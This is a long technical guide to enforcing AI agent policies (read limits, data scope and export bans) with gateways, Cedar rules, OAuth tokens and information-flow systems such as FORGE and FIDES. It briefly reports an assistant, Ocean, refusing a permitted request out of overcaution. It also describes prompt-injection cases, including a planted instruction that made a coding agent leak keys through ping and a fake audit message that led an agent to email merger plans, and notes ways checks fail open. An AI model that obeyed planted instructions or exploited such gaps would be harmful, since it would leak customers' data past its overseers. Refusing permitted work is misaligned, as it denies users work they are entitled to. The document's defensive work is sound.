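A limit on what Dana can make the agent read should be tied to the identity in her signed login token rather than to a session ID or a name in the tool's arguments, because neither the model nor the host can change the identity in a signed token.

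A counter's key needs to be stable as well as signed. A signed login token may contain its own serial number, for example, and a counter keyed to that number restarts whenever Dana gets a new token. AWS advises against such values and recommends stable ones, such as the user's ID, role or team.

The choice also depends on how the agent signs in to the systems it calls. If it exchanges Dana's token for one that still carries her identity, its calls count against her limit. If it signs in with its own account, the gateway can't distinguish Dana's calls from those of other support workers, so they all share one limit. With ten workers and a limit of 50 reads an hour for each identity, the first arrangement allows up to 500 reads an hour in total and the second allows 50.

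One person can use up a shared allowance and block everyone else. In one of AWS's examples, a group of users may make 100 requests a minute between them, so one user who makes 80 leaves 20 for the others. AWS adds a second limit of 20 requests a minute for each user. A request must pass both limits, so no user can take more than a fifth of the group's allowance. The support company could similarly limit each worker to 50 customers an hour and set the whole team's limit below the sum of the individual limits.

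### Gateway rate limits

AgentCore's gateway also has a rate limiter, which AWS introduced in August 2026 alongside support for Dogwood. It counts across sessions and can limit requests, simultaneous connections and the amount of text that a language model processes. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to control costs, for example when an agent keeps retrying a failed request.

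The company can give a separate allowance to each tool, each group of tools behind the same connection, each language model or each caller. It can identify callers by their AWS identity or by a field in the signed login token. It can also combine these keys, so that Dana has one allowance for `get_customer` and another for `find_customers`. But AWS's list of permitted keys doesn't include tool arguments, so the limiter can't keep a separate count for customer 4812. It counts 50 reads of one customer the same as one read each of 50 customers.

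It also has no hourly setting, because a rate must be per second or per minute, according to AWS's *RateConfig*. Even one request a minute is 60 an hour, which is too many. The setting accepts decimals, so the company could try 0.83 a minute, or roughly 50 an hour, but the limiter would probably still let through more than 50.

Kamino's tests suggest that the limiter is a token bucket. With a limit of two requests a minute, a refused caller was told to wait 30 seconds, the time needed for one new token. But after a period without calls, 14 requests in a row got through the same limit. A bucket that held 14 tokens and gained two a minute would admit 134 requests in an hour, 14 more than its stated rate suggests. At 0.83 tokens a minute, or 50 an hour, a bucket of the same size would admit about 64. The company would have to lower the rate to 0.6 a minute to keep the total to 50. Kamino didn't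 test a rate that low, so the company would need to measure the burst itself.

More seriously, the limiter lets requests through when it fails. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says this happens if the limiting service is unavailable or can't find the value it needs as a key, so AWS warns customers not to rely on the limiter alone for security. This is reasonable for managing traffic, since a fault in the limiter shouldn't stop every agent in a company. But if the limiter enforces a rule that protects customer records, that protection is lost during a fault.

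Configuration mistakes can have a similar effect. If the company writes a limit for Dana but no entry for other users, that limit does not apply to her colleagues' requests. A wildcard entry fixes this by giving each colleague a separate allowance.

The gateway applies rate limits before it checks the policy. If the agent calls `get_customer` ten times and the policy refuses every call, those calls still count as ten requests toward the limit. In a team with a shared allowance, a worker with no right to read customer records could use it all up for everyone else. AWS suggests a rate limit of zero for callers the policy would always refuse, so that the gateway rejects their requests without using the shared allowance.

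The limiter is still useful for the support agent. A limit of, say, 20 requests a minute for each worker would stop a runaway loop early, and the refusal includes how long to wait. But the company shouldn't rely on the limiter to enforce "50 customers an hour".

### A counter across sessions

According to AWS, Dogwood can't, for example, enforce a limit of ten transfers per customer per day across all of the customer's sessions, however the company words the rule. The support agent's hourly limit has the same problem if it is supposed to apply to Dana across conversations. The company needs a separate counter that no session can reset.

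One place for it is a request interceptor. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* calls interceptors the most flexible way to control access in detail. When Dana's agent asks for customer 4812, the interceptor could do the following:

1. It takes Dana's user ID from the signed token and 4812 from the arguments.
2. It removes reads more than an hour old from Dana's log.
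3. It counts the different customers left in the log, including 4812.
4. If the total is 50 or less, it records the read and lets the call continue. Otherwise it refuses the call.

The database that stores the log must complete steps 2 to 4 for one request before it starts them for the next. Suppose the log contains 49 customers and two requests for different new customers arrive together. If the interceptor counts 50 for each request before recording either, it allows both and Dana's total reaches 51.

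The interceptor could instead attach the total to the request and leave the decision to a Cedar rule. An auditor would then find the threshold of 50 among the company's other rules, and a manager could change it without editing the interceptor's code. But the interceptor must overwrite any total the model supplied.

For the daily transfer cap, the counter's key would be the customer's account number, which the model writes into the arguments. The transfer tool acts on the same number, so if the model changes it, the money comes from a different account with its own cap. The model could exceed an account's cap only if the tool accepts several forms of one number, such as with and without leading zeros, and the counter treats them as different accounts. The counter should therefore use the form that the database stores.

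The company must also decide whether to allow or refuse calls when the counter is unavailable. AWS's rate limiter allows them. Refusing them is better for a limit meant to prevent bulk copying of customer records, although Dana then couldn't look up anyone through the agent until the counter was working again.

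## Data scope: which records and fields an agent may see

Data scope is the set of records and fields that an agent may see. It is needed because a read limit only caps how much an agent reads. With a limit of 50 customers an hour, the support agent could still look up any 50 people in the database, including Dana's neighbours. A scoped agent still needs a read limit, because if 3,000 customers have open tickets, an agent that may see only those customers could copy all their records in a few minutes.

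A company can set scope at four levels:

| Level | Example for the support agent | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | May call `get_customer` but not `create_report` | The tool's name |
| Record | Only customers with an open ticket | The customer's id and the ticket's status |
| Field | Name and orders, but not card details | Which fields the response contains |
| Purpose | For a refund, but not for marketing | Why the agent wants the record |

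The gateway can check the tool level from the call alone. The other levels depend on facts that the call usually lacks.

### Translating "See only customers with an open ticket"

Turning this sentence into a rule takes five steps:

1. **Find the tools that "see" customers.** Both `get_customer` and `find_customers` return records to the agent. `create_report` sends them elsewhere, so the company has to decide whether the rule covers it too.
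2. **Connect customers to tickets.** The call `get_customer(4812)` contains a customer id and no ticket, so some program has to look up that customer's tickets.
3. **Define "open".** A ticket may be new, waiting for a reply or on hold, and the company must list which of these count.
4. **Decide whose ticket counts.** As written, the rule lets Dana's agent read a customer whose only ticket belongs to a colleague.
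5. **Write it as a ban with an exception,** not as a permit rule.

If an interceptor at the gateway looks up the ticket and adds the result to the request as `open_ticket`, the Cedar rule for `get_customer` is short:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_customer",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has open_ticket &&
  context.input.open_ticket == true
};
```

Without the `has` test, a missing value would cause an error and Cedar would skip the ban. The interceptor must also overwrite any `open_ticket` value the model wrote. If the company later gives the agent a tool for opening tickets, the agent could give itself access to any customer by opening a ticket.

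Tools often lack the facts that a scope rule needs. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added checks to the tools of an airline agent and a medical-records agent, and had to add arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. The airline's `cancel_ticket`, for instance, took only a ticket number, so it couldn't check whether the caller owned the ticket. They added a user id, which the check compares with the ticket's owner. In their experiments the model fills in that id, so a call would pass the check if the model supplied the owner's id instead of the caller's. The support company can avoid this problem by taking Dana's identity from her signed token and the ticket's status from the ticket system.

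### Where the ticket status comes from

The company can look up the status at the gateway, put it in the agent's access token or let the database filter the customers.

A lookup at the gateway gives an up-to-date answer but adds a query to each call. It suits `get_customer`, which requests one customer. A search for "Smith" can return several customers, so the interceptor would have to check each one in the response and remove those without an open ticket. If the ticket system is down, the rule above blocks every read.

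An access token is a signed credential that the agent sends with each call. It needs no lookup, but its contents are fixed when the sign-in service issues it. The sample token in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lasts an hour. Suppose the agent gets such a token at 10:00 with a list of customers who have open tickets, and customer 4812's ticket closes at 10:05. The agent can still read that customer's record for another 55 minutes. It also can't help a customer whose ticket opens at 10:05 until it gets a new token. The service that receives the token can instead ask the issuer about it on each call (introspection). The issuer can then return current facts, but each call needs a lookup again.

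The database can apply the condition in the query, returning a customer only if the tickets table contains an open ticket for them. This covers searches as well as single reads.

| Source of the status | How old it can be | Covers searches |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway lookup | Moments | Only by trimming the results |
| One-hour token | Up to an hour | Only if the token lists every allowed customer |
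| Database filter | Current, if the tickets are in the same database | Yes |

The database filter is the best choice when the company can use it. But many companies keep tickets in a separate product and copy them into the customer database on a schedule. If they do this nightly, the ticket statuses in the database can be older than those in a one-hour token.

None of these methods removes a record that the agent has already read. If Dana's conversation continues after the ticket closes, customer 4812's details are still in the model's input. The company would need the host to end the conversation or delete the record from it.

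### Why "read contacts" is too coarse

OAuth is the standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. The program requests one or more scopes, which are short names for permissions such as "read contacts". If the person agrees, an authorization server issues an access token for those scopes.

A scope of this kind covers a type of data and an action. A token for "read contacts" lets an agent read the contact details of customer 4812, who has an open ticket, and customer 4813, who has none. The company could create a scope called "read contacts with open tickets", but the customer database would still have to look up the tickets to enforce it.

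Developers can't predict which tools an agent will need for a task, which makes broad permissions more likely. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), agents request permission for everything they might do. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets developers mark some scopes as optional so that users can decline them. Dana could then stop the agent from changing contacts, but if she lets it read contacts, it can read all of them.

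Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell designed Rich Authorization Requests, also known as RFC 9396, for permissions that a scope can't express, such as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. The program sends a structured description of the access it wants. For one customer's contact details, it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "customer_information",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["contacts"],
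  "identifier": "4812"
}
```

A request that lists several actions and several data types covers every combination of them. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" give four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate descriptions.

The program doesn't need the customer's id in advance. In a medical example from the same specification, a program requests a patient record without giving a number, the user chooses a record, and the authorization server adds its identifier to the token. Similarly, when Dana starts work on a ticket, the support company's authorization server could find the ticket's customer and issue a token for that customer alone, which is much narrower than a list of everyone with an open ticket. Alternatively, the company could define its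 own field for the condition, such as `"ticket_status": "open"`. The token would then contain the condition instead of specific customer ids, and the customer database would check the current status on each call.

The specification standardizes the format of these descriptions but leaves most of their meaning to each API. It provides no general method for deciding which of two requests is broader. According to the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a program also can't discover from the specification how to build a valid request for an unfamiliar service. The draft proposes a machine-readable description to fix this. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that OAuth's standards group spent several meetings in September 2026 on whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The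 proposals under discussion are not yet standards.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Suppose Dana may open any customer's record herself, but the agent may see only the records of customers with open tickets. The database can apply the stricter rule only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from Dana's.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe two arrangements. In impersonation, the agent trades Dana's token for one that makes it indistinguishable from her, so the database would return any customer. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the new token can name both parties. A draft standard, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format, which for the support agent would include:

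```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent",
    "iss": "company-login",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the person whose permission the agent uses, and the `sub` inside `act` is the agent. The `iss` field names the system that assigned the agent's identifier, which is needed because two companies could both have a "support-agent". OAuth tokens may already contain an identifier for the registered application, but McGuinness points out that one registration can cover several agents.

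The draft standardizes the names and leaves each company to decide whether this agent may act for this user. For the support agent, the sensible policy is to allow a read only if both Dana and the agent may see the record. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar design at the software company Salesforce. When an agent works on a user's behalf, Salesforce passes that user's identity through every later call. One layer then applies rules for record types, rows and fields, and masks sensitive values. Krishnaprasad says the agent gets only what those rules permit, however it builds its request, but gives no test results.

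Exchanging tokens can also leave an agent with outdated permissions. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the company revokes Dana's token at 10:05, the agent's token may keep working unless the company has built a way to revoke both. A short lifetime limits how long the agent's token can outlast Dana's, and the token in their worked example lasts one minute.

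### Queries that don't reveal what will come back

Data scope is harder to enforce when a tool accepts free-form queries. A tool that accepts database commands is even less predictable than `find_customers`, because one command can combine several tables.

The software consultancy Evil Martians ran into this problem with Ocean, an assistant in its staffing and operations application that answered employees' questions by writing commands in SQL, the standard database query language. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, Platonov and Turner (2026) explain that Ocean could run any single command that read data but none that changed it. This seemed safe because most of the data was already open to the whole company. Then peer reviews moved into the same database, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

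The developers tested this on demonstration data by asking Ocean for all active review assignments, with the written feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything they had requested and added a column of reviewers' names. The test used no prompt injection or other trick. The application had rules about who could read reviews, but Ocean's commands went directly to the database, which didn't apply them. Ocean now also returns at most 500 rows per command, but this read limit wouldn't hide any of the scores.

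Removing SQL would have closed the leak but would also have stopped Ocean from answering questions nobody had planned for. The database, SQLite, has no access rules for individual users or rows. The developers also rejected a program that would rewrite each SQL command to add the missing restrictions, because employees' privacy would then depend on that program handling every command correctly.

Their remedy uses the application's existing rules. For each table, a developer declares which rows Ocean may return to the current user and which columns it may show. For peer reviews, Ocean may return only the user's own active assignments as a reviewer, without the feedback and score columns. Ocean can't use any table that has no declaration, including newly added ones.

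Ocean has two tools for querying data. The first runs SQL. Before a command runs, a parser lists every table in it, and the tool refuses the command unless every row and column of those tables is open to everyone. For protected tables, Ocean has to use the second tool, which applies the row and column rules itself and accepts only exact-match filters, a choice of visible columns, simple sorting and a limit. The parser was written for a different database, PostgreSQL, so the developers allow only SQL that works the same way in both.

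When they repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments and no feedback or scores. However, one question that combined reviews with project data took six tool calls, where previously a single SQL command could have joined the tables. Ocean also became too cautious and refused a request for "all reviews in the company", though it could have listed the reviews the employee was allowed to see. They fixed this by changing Ocean's instructions, without changing any access rule.

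Platonov and Turner check the boundary with ordinary code. In one test, they put a secret value in a protected table, ask Ocean to print the table, and search the answer for the secret. They use a language model to grade how useful the answers are, but a high grade can't offset a failed secrecy test. These tests cover only leaks the developers thought of, so the stronger reason to trust the design is that protected columns never reach the model.

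The support company could restrict `find_customers` in the same way. The tool would accept a name or an order number, add the open-ticket condition itself and return only listed fields. The field list should also apply to filters and sorting. If the agent could search for customers with a credit score below 500, it would learn which customers had low scores even if the results omitted the scores.

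### One patient per session

Some scope rules depend on what the agent has already read. Hong and colleagues created a safety policy for MedAgentBench, a set of test tasks for medical-records agents. One of the policy's rules limits each session to one patient. The agent may start with any patient, but the rest of the session must concern the patient whose record it reads first.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, enforce this rule with Cedar, which can't look back at earlier calls. A separate program therefore remembers the first patient id in the session, compares it with the id in each new call, and sets a flag if they differ. Adapted to customers, the rule is:

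```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context has session &&
  context.session has customer_mismatch &&
  context.session.customer_mismatch == true
};
```

In one session of the support agent, it would work like this:

| Call | Customer fixed for the session | Flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_customer(4812)` | None yet, so 4812 becomes the fixed customer | False | Allowed |
| `get_customer(5077)` | 4812 | True | Refused |
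| `get_customer(4812)` | 4812 | False | Allowed |
| `find_customers("Smith")` | 4812 | False | Allowed, and may return 30 customers |

The search gets through because the rule compares ids in the calls and doesn't check the results. When a search matches several patients, a related rule in the medical policy blocks all other tools until a narrower search leaves at most one match. But the agent has received the other patients' details by the time this rule applies, so the search tool itself has to withhold them.

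If the separate program fails and the flag is missing, the two `has` tests also keep the ban from applying, and the medical policy's general permit rule allows the call. Mondl and colleagues say their system blocks actions when the policy engine encounters an error, but a missing flag isn't an error here because the rule tests for it. Their rule about confirming changes to medical records is safer because it blocks a change unless the session information shows a confirmation. A company could do the same here by refusing every call unless the flag is present and false.

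Dogwood could express a similar rule without a separate program, as a read limit of one distinct customer per session. But if refused requests count toward the limit, a single mistaken id would also lock the agent out of the first customer's record. Comparing each call with the first id avoids that problem, but a mistake in the first call then fixes the session to the wrong person. The support company can avoid both problems by taking the customer's id from Dana's ticket before the agent makes any call. The rule then no longer depends on earlier calls, and the company can put that id in the token.

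### The same record for a different purpose

Suppose the company lets the agent read a customer's record when processing a refund but not when choosing people for a marketing campaign. The agent sends the same request in both cases, `get_customer(4812)` with Dana's token, so a rule that checks only the request must allow it for both tasks or refuse it for both.

A `purpose` argument distinguishes requests made for different purposes, but the model fills it in. The medical policy allows patient data to be used only for patient care, and Mondl and colleagues translate this into a rule that blocks any call whose stated purpose isn't exactly "patient care". An earlier version listed forbidden purposes and missed any that weren't on the list. The new rule would stop an agent that gave its purpose as research, and it leaves a record for auditors. It would not stop an agent that wrote "patient care"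 while compiling a mailing list, or a call to any tool that has no `purpose` argument.

The same policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. Mondl and colleagues turn this into a ban on requests for more than 50 results, a threshold they chose because legitimate queries in their data were usually for 10 or fewer. This replaces a rule about scope with a read limit, so an agent could still request 50 records unrelated to its task.

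A stated purpose is more reliable when it comes from software that the model doesn't control. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example based on Norway's health system, in which a physical therapist wants a patient's records from another institution. The therapist's records system sends the reason, "Clinical treatment", along with the therapist's profession and department. The authorization server confirms who the therapist is and decides whether policy allows the access.

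The support company could take the purpose from the ticket in the same way. When Dana opens a refund ticket, the host would request a token for refunds, which the model could not change. Marketing could use a separate agent with its own identity, able to read only the names and addresses of customers who had agreed to receive offers. The company would replace a rule about purpose with rules about tools, records and fields, which software can check. Dana could still label a ticket wrongly, but the label would stay on record under her name.

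A purpose limit controls why the agent may read a record, but not how it uses the record afterwards. Once the agent has read customer 4812's orders for a refund, it could use them in the same conversation to write a promotional email. Since the read was legitimate, the company would have to catch the misuse at the `send_email` call, where the check would have to detect that the message contains data the agent read for a refund.

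## Export bans: what counts as data leaving

Export means moving data across a boundary defined in the policy, but "Never export customer data" doesn't define one. The boundary could be the edge of the company's computer systems or the group of people entitled to see a particular record. The choice changes which everyday actions count as exports.

### Five cases

| What the agent does | Does data leave the company's systems? | Does it reach someone not entitled to it? |
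|---|---|---|
| Emails customer 4812 her own record | Yes | No |
| Shows the record to Dana | No | No, if Dana handles the ticket |
| Copies it into a ticket system run by another company | Yes | Depends on who can read the tickets there |
| Sends it to the model's provider | Yes | Depends on what the provider may do with it |
| Emails an outsider the average spending of all customers | Yes | Usually not |

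If an export ban covers all data that leaves the company's systems, the agent can't email a customer about her own account. A ban that only covers sending data to people who aren't entitled to see it allows that email, but enforcing it requires knowing whom the record describes and who will receive it.

Unless the company runs the model itself, every record the agent reads goes to the model's provider as part of the model's input. This transfer is easy to overlook because it happens before the agent calls any tool that sends data out. If it counts as export, the agent violates the ban the first time it calls `get_customer`.

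Two averages can reveal one person's data even if neither includes an individual record. If 100 customers spent $80 on average and 99 of them spent $75 on average, the remaining customer spent $575 (100 × 80 − 99 × 75). A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, since both groups are large.

The support company could settle all five cases by defining an export of customer data as sending information from a customer's record to anyone other than that customer, an employee entitled to see it, or a vendor on an approved list. The ticket system and the model's provider would go on the list if their contracts protect the data. A person would approve any statistics before they leave the company.

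### Blocking tools or listing destinations

Four kinds of rule can enforce such a ban, and the table runs from the bluntest to the most selective.

| Kind of rule | For the support agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block export tools | No `send_email` or `create_report` | Stops legitimate email too |
| List destinations | Email only the ticket's customer | Ignores what the message contains |
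| Scan content | No email containing a Social Security number | Misses data without a recognizable pattern |
| Track data | No email that depends on another customer's record | Blocks harmless messages |

The company can easily block `send_email` and `create_report` in Cedar by leaving out their permit rules, or by adding forbid rules so that a later permit can't restore access. The agent can still draft a reply for Dana to send herself.

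Finding every tool that can send data is difficult because a tool's name often doesn't show whether it can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a planted instruction made the coding agent Claude Code send secret keys to an attacker through `ping`, a command for testing network connections. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data, but not for `ping`. Even `find_customers` could export data if an outside vendor runs the search, since the query may contain a customer's details.

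A destination list lets the agent keep its email tool. Suppose an interceptor at the gateway looks up the address of the ticket's customer and adds it to the request as `ticket_email`, overwriting anything the model wrote there:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has ticket_email &&
  context.input.to == context.input.ticket_email
};
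```

If the lookup fails, the rule blocks the email. The comparison is exact because a rule that accepted any `to` field ending in the company's own domain might let through a field with two addresses, one of them outside the company.

This is probably the best first rule for the support company, since an attacker who plants a command can no longer choose where the data goes. But the rule doesn't cover what the message contains, so the agent could still email customer 5077's record to customer 4812.

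### Scanning the content

A content scan looks for sensitive information in the text that the agent is about to send. The bank's ban on Social Security numbers in dispute filings is one example. Adapted to the support agent's email, AWS's rule looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["US_SOCIAL_SECURITY_NUMBER"],
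    [context.input.body]
  ).maxConfidenceScore()
   .greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The detector's confidence scores run from 0.0 to 1.0, according to AWS's *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResultEntry*, so the default threshold of 0.2 is cautious. If the detector scores a nine-digit order number at 0.3, the rule blocks the email even though it contains no Social Security number. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would let that email through, but it would also let through a real Social Security number scored at 0.4. For a related check that looks for harmful content, AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* leaves the choice of threshold to the customer and suggests a low one where strict blocking matters most.

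The gateway can run the same checks on what the agent sends and what it receives. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), policies have been able since June 2026 to scan the inputs of calls to tools, other agents and models, as well as the outputs of authorized actions. The company could therefore stop a Social Security number from reaching the agent, though the policy engine can't remove the number and send the rest.

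Scanning suits data with a fixed format, which most customer data lacks. "Your neighbour's refund is late because her card was declined" discloses customer data without containing any numbers. A broader scan for names and addresses would catch more, but it would also flag a customer's own name in an email to her, because it detects names without checking who is entitled to read them.

### Tracking where the data came from

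Data-flow tracking, which researchers call information-flow control, labels data at its source and copies the label to everything that depends on that data. For example, each result of `get_customer` might get the label "customer data". When the agent tries to send something out, a rule checks the label, so the software doesn't have to recognize the data in the message.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called FORGE. It first circulated as PCAS. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), that version's main result was a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

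FORGE records what happens as a graph of events. For the support agent, the events might be:

1. Dana asks the agent to tell customer 4812 when her refund will arrive.
2. The agent calls `get_customer(4812)`.
3. The tool returns the record, which includes a note that the customer wrote.
4. The agent proposes a `send_email` call.

An arrow runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on every message in its input, so event 4 counts as dependent on event 3 regardless of what the email contains.

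The rules are in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. In the version below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines label an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The next two do the same for secret data. Each definition is recursive, so the labels pass along a chain of dependent events of any length. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message has both labels.

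Palumbo and colleagues designed this rule against prompt injection, so it applies only when untrusted input is present as well as secret data. It fits the company's ban badly. The customer's note could contain a planted command, so the record in event 3 is both untrusted and secret, and the rule blocks the reply to customer 4812. Without the note, the rule would let the agent email the record to a stranger. For a plain export ban, the company would drop the `Tainted` condition and add an exception for the customer herself.

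The reference monitor holds each proposed action until it decides whether to allow it. It collects facts about the action, the caller's verified identity and the events that the action depends on. If the graph is still missing some of those events, the monitor waits. It then evaluates the rules, and as in Cedar, any `Deny` overrides an `Allow`. FORGE tests whether an earlier event could have influenced the present action, whereas Dogwood's rules test whether the event happened. However, Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a rule like "50 an hour" needs extra bookkeeping.

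FORGE's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the graph is complete. A missing arrow could let customer data out, while an extra one may cause an unnecessary refusal.

`create_report` needs special treatment because it reads records and sends them in one call. When the monitor checks the call, the records aren't in the graph yet and have no label. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) handles such tools by declaring in advance what data each tool will read. The system then checks the label that the call would produce instead of the agent's current label.

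### CaMeL and FIDES

Unlike FORGE, which leaves the agent's design unchanged, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES change it so that the main model doesn't have to read untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces CaMeL and FIDES to the dual-model pattern, in which a second model reads the untrusted data but can't call any tools.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so a command planted in that data can't add steps. It also checks where the data in each step came from, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that these checks happen only if someone supplies policies.

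FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan as it goes. It stores restricted results in variables and shows the model only their names. If Dana asks the agent to send customer 4812 her record, the model can put the variable in the email without reading the record. When the next step depends on the contents, the second model answers a narrow question in a fixed format. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

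Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its agent toolkit in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers set the highest confidentiality level each tool accepts. For example, a developer could label customer records "private" and set the limit for `send_email` to "public". A blocked call can go to a person for approval. However, the toolkit treats data from an unlabelled source as trusted and public, so forgetting to label `get_customer` would leave every customer record unprotected.

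### FORGE in tests

The test closest to an export ban used an agent with access to classified files and email. A planted message, disguised as a compliance audit, contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under FORGE, it never sent them, and it still sent a legitimate email every time. The rule worked as designed in these tests, but five trials with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are too few to estimate a failure rate.

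Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to divert agents from banking, travel and office tasks. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
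|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Reminder and a list of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Reminder and FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Reminder and FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FIDES's policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. FORGE's policy checks the call's arguments separately. It allows an email if the address came from the user or a trusted record, even if the agent has since read something untrusted. Compared with FIDES's policy, this almost doubled the number of completed tasks, with nearly the same protection. The comparison probably understates how well FIDES as a whole performs, because it used FIDES's policy with AgentDojo's standard agent, without FIDES's hidden variables.

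FORGE's policy isn't an export ban either, because it accepts addresses that come from the user, including a stranger's address that Dana types into her request.

Most of the remaining "successes" were calls that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark counted anyway. Without them, the rate for FORGE's policy falls to 0.2%. The other successes came from an attack meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls but not the text of answers, so it also wouldn't stop the support agent from disclosing a record in a chat window.

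GPT-4o is an old model, and Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models resist its planted instructions without any defence. The attack rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The loss of completed tasks may also be smaller with newer models, which can recover from a refusal. Three newer models attempted τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with and without FORGE, and had the service policy in their instructions both times. Adding FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

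### Checking a translated policy

Palumbo and colleagues also use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, and they check the translation in three ways. First, they split the policy into numbered requirements and confirm that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. Second, a model that hasn't read the original policy describes each rule in plain language, and they compare that description with the requirement. Third, they check that the rules reach the same verdicts as a language model on recorded calls.

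Five translations of an airline's policy were each tested in 15 new runs. Two succeeded in every run, as did a policy written by hand, while the worst succeeded in 67%. Yet all five had agreed with the language model on every recorded call. Most failures came from rules that blocked legitimate cancellations, for example by requiring every customer to give a reason. The recordings contained three decisions about cancellations, and all three were violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched them.

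An export ban could pass the same check for the same reason. If the company's log contains no legitimate email to a customer, a rule that blocks all email will match every recorded verdict.

### When labels spread too far

The main objection to data-flow tracking is that labels accumulate until nearly everything is off limits. Each result the agent reads can add a label, and nothing removes one. After its first `get_customer` call, the support agent couldn't even email a customer the shop's opening hours. Microsoft acknowledges this about FIDES: once untrusted text enters the agent's input, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly drops it.

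Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents would help. They split tasks of up to 20 tool calls among several agents and measured the share of calls that ran with a sensitive label. The share fell when they used more agents, and also when they gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. The support company could keep the agent that reads records separate from the one that answers general questions. But labels still spread in the best arrangement, where agents exchanged only the data that the task required. If every agent is linked directly to every other, the number of connections to monitor also grows, from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Because the simulation used no language models and didn't allow labels to be removed, and a labelled call isn't necessarily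 blocked, the results don't show how much work an agent would lose.

**Exceptions per recipient.** A label can list the people allowed to read the data instead of just marking it as secret. Microsoft describes such read-access lists as one form of confidentiality label. When the agent combines data from two records, only people on both lists may receive the result:

| What the agent has read | Who may receive its next message |
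|---|---|
| No customer data | Anyone |
| Customer 4812's record | Customer 4812 and support staff |
| The records of customers 4812 and 5077 | Support staff |

FORGE's language can express the same idea by recording whose data each event depends on:

```
HasDataOf(e, c) :- CustomerRecord(e, c).
HasDataOf(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasDataOf(f, c).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasDataOf(a, c), not SentTo(a, c).
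```

The last line blocks an outside email if it depends on any customer other than its recipient. This is close to what the company meant by its ban, and it works well if each conversation concerns one customer. If Dana asks about two, the agent can't email either of them from that conversation. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more records can't fix this, because each new record can only shorten the list of allowed recipients.

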